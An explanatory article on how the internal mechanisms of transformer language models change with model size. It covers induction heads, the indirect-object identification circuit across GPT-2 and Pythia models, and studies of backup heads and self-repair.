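# How the Internal Mechanisms of Language Models Change with Model Size

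## What a mechanism is and how it is compared across model sizes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it, or parts of it, from the trained network. A mechanism is one such part. It consists of particular components, what each of them computes, and how their outputs combine to produce a behaviour.

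Researchers have worked out many of these mechanisms in small models, but the models people use every day are far larger. To tell whether a mechanism carries over, we first need to define what counts as the same mechanism in two different networks.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one running vector for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer of the network takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. Apart from some rescaling, the final vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers' components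 added, so a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed.

A layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and several of them work in parallel. The MLP, the feed-forward part, processes each position separately; MLPs account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. What a head adds at position *i* is

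h_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, W_V and W_O are matrices that fix what the head copies, and the weights A_ij fix where it copies from. To get the weights, the head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight. Where to copy from and what to copy are separate calculations.

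After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

### An induction head at work

The best-understood mechanism in transformers is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. The mechanism needs two heads. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. In the text "red pear, blue plum, red", if each word and each comma is one token, this head adds a record of "red" to the position of "pear".

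| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | pear | , | blue | plum | , | red |
| Record of the token before | none | red | pear | , | blue | plum | , |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 7, its query encodes the current token, "red". Its keys come from the bottom row of the table, so the query matches the key at position 2, where that row contains "red". The head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, "pear", which raises that token's logit.

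The same procedure can also favor the wrong token. At position 6 the current token is a comma. The earlier comma came just before "blue", so the head makes "blue" more likely, but the text continues with "red". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw errors like this in trained models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Once induction heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

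Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on token pairs learned in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a statistical version, in which the later head gathers every earlier successor of the current item and the logits reflect how often each successor appeared.

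### Circuits, ablation and patching

The previous-token head and the induction head together form a circuit. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) define a circuit as the smallest connected part of a model that is faithful to its behaviour on a task. To test faithfulness, they run the model on a normal prompt and replace the activations (the values computed during the run) everywhere outside the circuit with activations from a different, "corrupted" prompt. They accept the smallest set they find that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that other studies usually show only that a set of components is sufficient, leaving open whether a smaller set would be too.

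Ablation is the simplest way to find components that may belong to a circuit. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and observes how the model's behavior changes. This removes all the information the component was carrying, including information irrelevant to the behavior being studied. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the model's activations on the first (the source), then runs the model on the second (the destination) while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart.

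In the fruit example, suppose the source prompt is "red fig, blue plum, red" and the destination prompt is "red pear, blue plum, red". If patching in the induction head's output at the last position changes the prediction from "pear" to "fig", that head carries the answer. Patching in the previous-token head's output at position 2 has no effect, because "red" is at position 1 in both prompts and the head writes the same record. A different source, such as "green pear, blue plum, red", reveals this head's role. Patching from that source changes the record at position 2 to "green", so the induction head's match with the final "red" fails. Patching finds only the components that process the difference between the two prompts, so someone who tried only the first pair would miss the previous-token head.

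The same procedure works on models of ordinary size. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies it to models including OLMo-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. It uses prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", with "actor" replacing "linguist" in the destination prompt. The patch works at the position of that first noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so the information moves between those positions somewhere in between. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a fact off the activations, gives weaker evidence because it shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) turns to patching for this reason.

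Redundancy complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose two induction heads do the same job. Ablating either one leaves the answer intact, so neither looks necessary. If the model is instead run on a corrupted prompt, restoring either head's original activation brings the answer back, so each looks sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. A near-zero ablation score can therefore mean that a head does nothing or that another head does the same job in its place, and larger models generally have more heads that could do so.

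The choice of measure also affects comparisons across model sizes. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Models of different sizes will rarely start with the same probability, so an identical contribution can look large in one and trivial in another. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, though a patch that merely damages the model can also raise it by lowering the wrong answer's score. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corruption could change the conclusion in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

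### Features and transcoders

Attention heads are convenient units of analysis, but most neurons inside an MLP are not, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept an overlapping combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each represent one recognisable concept. One tool for finding features is a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate an MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then trace a circuit through those units instead of the neurons. Each model needs its own transcoder,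 so when a feature appears in one model size but not another, the cause may be a difference in transcoder quality.

### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Two models can produce the same behaviour by different algorithms. For example, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second induction method in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On the fruit text, an earlier head would find the first "red" and copy its position number, 1, to the end of the text. The induction head would then add one to that number and attend to position 2. The prediction is "pear" with either method, and a test that measured only predictions, or only where the induction head attends, could not tell the two methods apart.

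Two models can also run the same algorithm on different components. Heads within a layer have no fixed order, so head 1 of layer 3 need not do the same job in two training runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that components in two models should at least meet the same functional definition. Researchers can then check separately whether the components appear at the same depth, form at the same stage of training, connect to the same neighbours or occupy similar regions of the weights. Trott compared heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each had nine training runs from different random starting points. In every size, such heads emerged after about 2 billion tokens of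 training, slightly earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their location was much less consistent. Even among the runs of the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Trott measured only attention patterns, so his result shows that the heads attend to similar things but not how they affect predictions.

The claim that "the larger model does it too" may be about behaviour, the algorithm or the components, and evidence for one does not establish the others. A mechanism known from a small model can differ in a larger one in four ways.

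A larger model may run the same algorithm with different components, or with more of them. Tigges and colleagues report that in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the algorithms and the types of component tended to stay the same across sizes, while the circuits were larger in larger models.

A circuit may also be bigger because several components do the same job in parallel. Elhage and colleagues mention that large models form many induction heads. Counting components cannot distinguish this duplication from a computation that has more steps or divides the work more finely. Removing the components one at a time and then all together can help. If the single removals have little effect and the joint removal has a large one, the remaining components were compensating for each one removed.

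A mechanism can also remain intact as models grow but become less causally important than another. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility as an objection to their own hypothesis that induction heads drive most in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the context grows). Heads in larger models can cooperate in ways that small models don't have room for, and above some size this cooperation might account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The induction heads would still be there and would still pass the random-token test, so an inventory of heads would not reveal the shift. Detecting it requires comparing causal effects at each size.

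Finally, a mechanism may appear only above some size. This is the hardest case to establish because it depends on not finding the mechanism in the smaller model. That model may fail the task and so have no working circuit, or the tools may have missed one. The threshold may also depend on something other than size. Ordinary induction heads need at least two layers, because one head has to use another's output, so a one-layer model of any width lacks them. When Olsson and colleagues changed the attention calculation so that each key included some of the previous token's key, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning seen in deeper models.

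### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference between models to their number of parameters, a researcher has to keep everything else the same, and few model families allow this. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* models for this purpose, although other things still change with size. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text in the same order for about 300 billion tokens, with 154 snapshots of each saved during training.

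| Pythia model | Parameters outside the token tables | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The 1-billion-parameter model has more than twice as many parameters as the 410-million-parameter model but only a third as many heads, so the number of induction heads could easily drop from the smaller model to the larger for reasons unrelated to scale itself. Equal training is also ambiguous, because 300 billion tokens is roughly 4,300 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. With only one training run per size, a difference between two sizes may also come from variation between runs, as Trott's 14-million-parameter models illustrate.

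Comparisons across model families are even weaker, because data, tokenisation and attention design all change along with size. The researcher can still control the prompts, the corruption and the metric, and should keep them identical for every model. The result holds only for prompts of that kind.

Researchers rely on small models for practical reasons. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest transformers because they could read an algorithm directly from the weights, which they could not do once the models included MLPs. Larger models also take more compute to study. The more exact patching methods need more runs as the model grows, so Tigges and colleagues used a faster approximation based on gradients, and even then left the two largest Pythia models out of their search for circuits. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied mainly on correlations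 for those. The evidence therefore tends to get weaker as models get larger, and Olsson and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

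## The circuit that identifies the indirect object, from GPT-2 small to larger models

A model that reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a model can solve the task by choosing the name that doesn't repeat. Since 2022, researchers have traced how several models of different sizes do this, so their circuits can be compared directly.

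### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

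"Interpretability in the Wild" found the heads responsible with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. This method replaces one head's output with its value from a sentence of the same shape that contains three unrelated names. Every other head is held at its original output, so the change can reach only one chosen destination, such as the logits. If the logit difference falls, the head contributes to the answer by that route. The search began with the heads that affect the logits directly, then moved backward through the model to the heads that affect those.

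The table lists the main heads in the order information flows through them. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Head class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the repetition and its position |
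| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "and" | marks the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one. The induction heads attend to "and", the word after the first "John", because the previous-token heads have copied information about "John" there. An induction head normally helps to predict the token it attends to, but "and" is not a useful answer here, and the later heads use the position instead. When Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with a different position signal, the logit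 difference fell at least 88% as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") bring this information to the final "to". It changes the queries of the name movers there, so they attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary". A name mover copies whatever name it attends to. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the matrices that determine what these heads copy, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

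The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name repeats and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were altered. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for one that points to the other name. T is 1 if the signal carries the original name, 0 if it carries an unrelated one and −1 if it carries the other name in the sentence. Reversing the position signal alone gave a measured logit difference of −0.99, enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing both gave −3.16, nearly the mirror image of the normal result. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. Wang and colleagues expect that the position signal mostly encodes the distance between the two "John"s, since lengthening the start of the sentence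 made almost no difference.

The negative name movers lower the model's score for the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong. The remaining 8 of the circuit's 26 heads are backup name movers, which a later section covers.

If the model relies on detecting duplicates, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse it. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted in the middle, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without it. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

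Comparisons with larger models start from a good but incomplete description of GPT-2 small. The circuit's 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is replaced by its average. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and some left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, compared with a value of 3.56 before any removal. Components outside the circuit must therefore be able to produce much of the logit difference. The researchers also left the MLPs running, and the model can't perform the task without those after the first layer.

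### What changed in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters and 24 layers. As in the small model, only a few heads affected the logits directly, but some of these heads didn't attend to the names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, then traced the full circuit. The model preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their sentences, and they report finding all the components known from the small model. Duplicate-token and induction heads feed inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, which redirect mover heads, most of which are in layers 14 to 19.

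Head 19.1, the single important negative mover in GPT-2 medium, behaved differently. It attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps the model. Path patching showed that it was the most important of the heads that affect the logits directly. Its queries depend on a mostly separate set of earlier heads, so it can attend to one name while the ordinary movers attend to the other. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this separation may result from scale, though two models are too few to tell.

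They then tested whether the model also uses this circuit for other tasks. In their Colored Objects task, the prompt describes objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were common to both. Only 3 of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium used for an unrelated task about years were also in the indirect-object circuit.

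The main difference was in the middle of the circuit. For Colored Objects, heads that gather information about the question direct the movers toward the right color. The inhibition heads are also active, but they don't help because they spread their attention over all the colors. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colors. This raised accuracy on Colored Objects from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 gave 78.1%. The movers also attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

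This repair can't be used to improve the model, because it requires knowing beforehand which colors are wrong. But it is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and movers works outside the original task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 medium can't use the link by itself because its inhibition heads act before the information about the question is complete. A deeper model could have further inhibition heads in later layers. They didn't test this, but it would explain how a larger model might reuse an existing mechanism for a new task.

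### Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit over a wider range of sizes and over the course of training. They gave Pythia models four tasks:

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 |
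| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

To corrupt the prompt in the indirect-object task, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer. At each checkpoint, they scored the connections between components and built the circuit from the highest-scoring ones, stopping once it met their 80% criterion. Each circuit could use at most 5% of all connections.

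All the models except the 70-million-parameter one ended training at about the same level of performance, but larger models didn't always reach that level sooner. On the indirect-object task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned at about the pace of the 160-million one. In all the models that Tigges and colleagues analyzed, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the rise in performance.

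The heads that fill these roles can change later in training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task. A similar change occurred in the greater-than task, which relies on successor heads. These heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Toward the end of training, head 9 of layer 5 lost this behavior while head 0 of layer 11 gained it. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance steady during such changes, but they didn't test that. The set of components in a circuit was generally more stable in the larger models.

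To check whether the algorithm stayed the same through these exchanges, they measured three links in the indirect-object circuit. For each link, they calculated how much of the relevant heads' total effect came from heads of the expected type. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for over 70% of the heads' direct effect on the logits. S-inhibition heads generally accounted for over 50% of the effect on the name movers, as did induction and duplicate-token heads for the effect on the S-inhibition heads. These shares stayed fairly level through training and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison for this circuit begins at 160 million parameters because the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

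With a share just above 50%, nearly half could come from heads that do something else. The test for the earliest link was also lenient. A head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to qualify, although Tigges and colleagues then inspected the heads by hand. The results support the claim that the same three steps are present at every size, but they are weaker evidence that the larger models have no additional way of finding the answer.

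Some of the circuit's components differ between models. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name, whereas the larger Pythia models use both. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict, also behave differently. In GPT-2 small, they suppress "Mary". In Pythia, both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that appears more often, "John".

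| Model | Duplicate-token heads in the circuit | Name mainly pushed down | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | yes | "Mary" | harmful |
| Pythia-160M | no | "John" | helpful |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | yes | "John" | helpful |
| Larger Pythia models, to 2.8B | yes | "John" | helpful |

Model size alone doesn't explain either difference. The smallest model in the table has duplicate-token heads, but the slightly larger Pythia-160M lacks them. Suppression is harmful in GPT-2 small but helpful in Pythia-160M, which is nearly the same size. Suppression is also helpful in GPT-2 medium, so model family alone doesn't explain that difference either.

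Tigges and colleagues point out that they could only use tasks that small models can solve. More complex tasks might allow more algorithms, and larger models might then learn different ones. This is a serious limitation because the choice of tasks favors finding continuity. Choosing the name that doesn't repeat is among the simplest language tasks, and a 160-million-parameter model does it almost as well as a 2.8-billion-parameter one, so training puts little pressure on the larger model to learn a better algorithm. Tigges and colleagues also tracked the algorithm in detail for only one of their four tasks, identifying the indirect object. They looked at the greater-than circuit briefly, and the other two tasks depend mainly on MLPs, whose roles are harder to identify.

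### Do larger models use larger circuits?

Averaged over all checkpoints, the number of components in a circuit rose with model size on every task. The correlation was 0.72 for both indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues conclude that in larger models more heads take on the same role, instead of each becoming more specialized.

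These correlations are less certain than they look. They rest on only six Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the greater-than task does. For indirect-object identification, the smallest circuit is in the 70-million-parameter model, which can't do the task, and the averages include early checkpoints at which no model could. Parameter count also doesn't exactly track the number of attention heads, and chance differences between training runs may affect the trend. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds more runs but stops at 410 million parameters, so it can't settle this for the larger models.

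The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the indirect-object circuit in three models, one prompt at a time. The method starts from the components that affect the answer directly. For each head, it removes contributions from earlier components until the head no longer attends to the token in question, keeps the contributions the head needed, and repeats the process further back. An earlier version of the method estimated the effect on attention less accurately and kept many unnecessary components.

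| Model | Components, earlier method | Components, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 |

The earlier method finds a circuit in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, that is more than five times the size of Pythia-160M's. The new method finds one about 14% larger. On gendered pronouns, the new method finds 8 components in Gemma, compared with 27 in GPT-2 small and 33 in Pythia-160M. These figures show that an apparent growth in circuit size can come largely from the method. They don't refute the Pythia correlations, because Franco and colleagues compare different model families and keep what the heads' attention depends on, while Tigges and colleagues keep what preserves 80% of performance.

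Counting heads can also miss how the work is divided among them. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined the task in Gemma-3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Of the heads that carry the answer to the last token, the strongest restored only 27% of the difference between the two names, and three of the top ten showed no tendency to copy names. These results fit the idea that larger models spread the task over more heads, but they could also arise because Gemma and GPT-2 are different model families.

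### Models of the same size from different families

If size determined the mechanism, models of equal size would use the same one. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this on three models, each using about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional transformers trained on different data. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total but uses only some of its MLP units for each token. Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and counted how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The changes below are in percentage points.

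| Model | Top prediction correct | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without S-inhibition heads | Without name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | +1 | −18 |

Each of the three models depends most on a different type of head, which counts against any simple claim that the circuit carries over between models. They differ in this way even though all three do the task well, scoring the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts.

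But the test can't show that the models use different algorithms. Tigges and colleagues found working name movers in Pythia 1B, yet removing the heads Xu identified as name movers slightly improved the model's performance. Xu selected these heads only by their attention to the right name, and in GPT-2 small the negative name movers attend to that name too. If Xu's set mixes heads that make the right name more likely with heads that make it less likely, removing them all could easily have little net effect. Other heads may also take over after a removal. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia 1B's accuracy fell by 53 points and it favored the wrong name on average.

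The choice of metric also affects which heads appear to matter. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed its top prediction, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so by that second metric the heads are clearly part of the mechanism. The section on attention design discusses *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which extends the comparison to Qwen2.5.

Even one model may use different circuits for the task. Franco and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the circuit depends strongly on whether "John" or "Mary" comes first, while in Pythia-160M it depends more on small changes of wording. Across prompts in four languages, they found that the same components were often involved but the signals between them differed. Averaging a circuit over many templates can obscure such differences, so how similar two models look may depend on the mix of prompts.

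Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task. In his test it scored the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, which would suggest that the ability appears somewhere between 124 million and 1 billion parameters. Other results contradict this. Wang and colleagues measured the 99.3%, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes GPT-2 small as nearly perfect by logit difference, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counts 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7%. Differences in scoring could explain some of this spread, because the right name can score above the wrong one but below a word like "the". They can't explain Xu's 57%, which compares only the two names. His figure is the outlier and is poor evidence for a size threshold.

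## Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to supply the right name in their place. They picked the eight heads with the strongest influence on the logits after this change and called them backup name movers.

In the intact model, these eight heads behave in different ways. Four closely resemble ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to "John" and "Mary" and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

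Researchers first found backup heads in a small model. To find out whether larger models have more of this duplication, they need to measure how much of a removed head's effect the rest of the model restores.

### Direct effect, total effect and repair

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the logits, with every other component held at its normal output. Its total effect, which ablation measures, is the change in the final logits when the component's output changes and later components recompute theirs.

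Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. If nothing else reacted, removing it would cost 2.0. The actual loss is 0.6, so the rest of the model has restored 1.4, or 70%. This restored part is called self-repair, and it could come about like this:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed head | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Backup head | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
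| Suppressing head | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Final normalization | | | +0.2 |
| Net change | | | −0.6 |

Only the backup head takes over work from the removed head. The suppressing head was already suppressing the right answer and now does so less, as GPT-2 small's negative name movers would if the name were less strongly predicted. Normalization divides the final vector by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head often shrinks that vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger.

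The total effect of ablating a head can also exceed its direct effect. S-inhibition heads, for example, add little directly to the logits, but the name movers rely on them to copy the correct name. Measured self-repair is therefore the amount of compensation minus any such indirect damage.

### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behavior in a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model has 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as GPT-2 small. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". At the last token, they replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements per prompt, and measured the logit of the model's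 original top prediction.

When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention heads of layer 20 contributed more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit of the top prediction, which the paper calls erasure. After the removal, these MLPs lowered it less because there was less to erase.

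These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the repair in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from weaker erasure. At that depth, the model replaced little of the lost layer's contribution and had mostly stopped counteracting a signal that was no longer there.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Chinchilla's developers didn't use dropout, but the model still repaired itself. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way, but they didn't test this.

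### Repair on ordinary text

Both results come from narrow tasks, and one comes from removing whole layers, which is a drastic intervention. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the resulting drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect on that logit.

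For many heads, the loss was smaller than the direct effect. The same was true in other models, including GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The amount differed a lot between heads, and Rushing and Nanda report no trend with model size.

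The repair was also incomplete. Removing a repaired head still did some harm on average, but the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. The model could restore almost nothing on one token and overcompensate so much on another that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, although Rushing and Nanda call that observation anecdotal.

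Some repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later component to compensate for them. (In Pythia models the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel.) Only the final normalization can be responsible. If S is the normalization factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, the change in a logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

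where ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. A ratio of just 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap between two tokens whose logits were 10 apart. That is a noticeable amount when a head's direct effect seldom goes far above 1.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They acknowledge that this number is rough. It applies to the tokens on which the head matters most, and they had to cap each token's share between 0% and 100% because the uncapped shares were too extreme to average.

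The weaker erasure was traced to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final MLP layer restored 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The most helpful neuron varied. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Does self-repair grow with model size?

No study so far appears to show self-repair increasing with size, and the most direct measurement suggests that it decreases. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on indirect object identification. They set the outputs of the strongest name-retrieving heads (roughly, the name movers) to zero, one after another, until each model had lost a direct effect of about 0.8. If zeroing a whole head would have removed too much, they weakened it instead. They matched the lost effect rather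 than the number of heads because the same number of heads can contribute more to the answer in one model than in another. They chose which heads to remove or weaken using one set of prompts, then measured the response on 2,000 new ones.

The table gives their results in logits. A negative loss means that the logit difference rose after the removal. The last column is the part of the direct effect that didn't reach the answer.

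| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs and normalization | Loss in the answer | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 46% |
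| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 32% |

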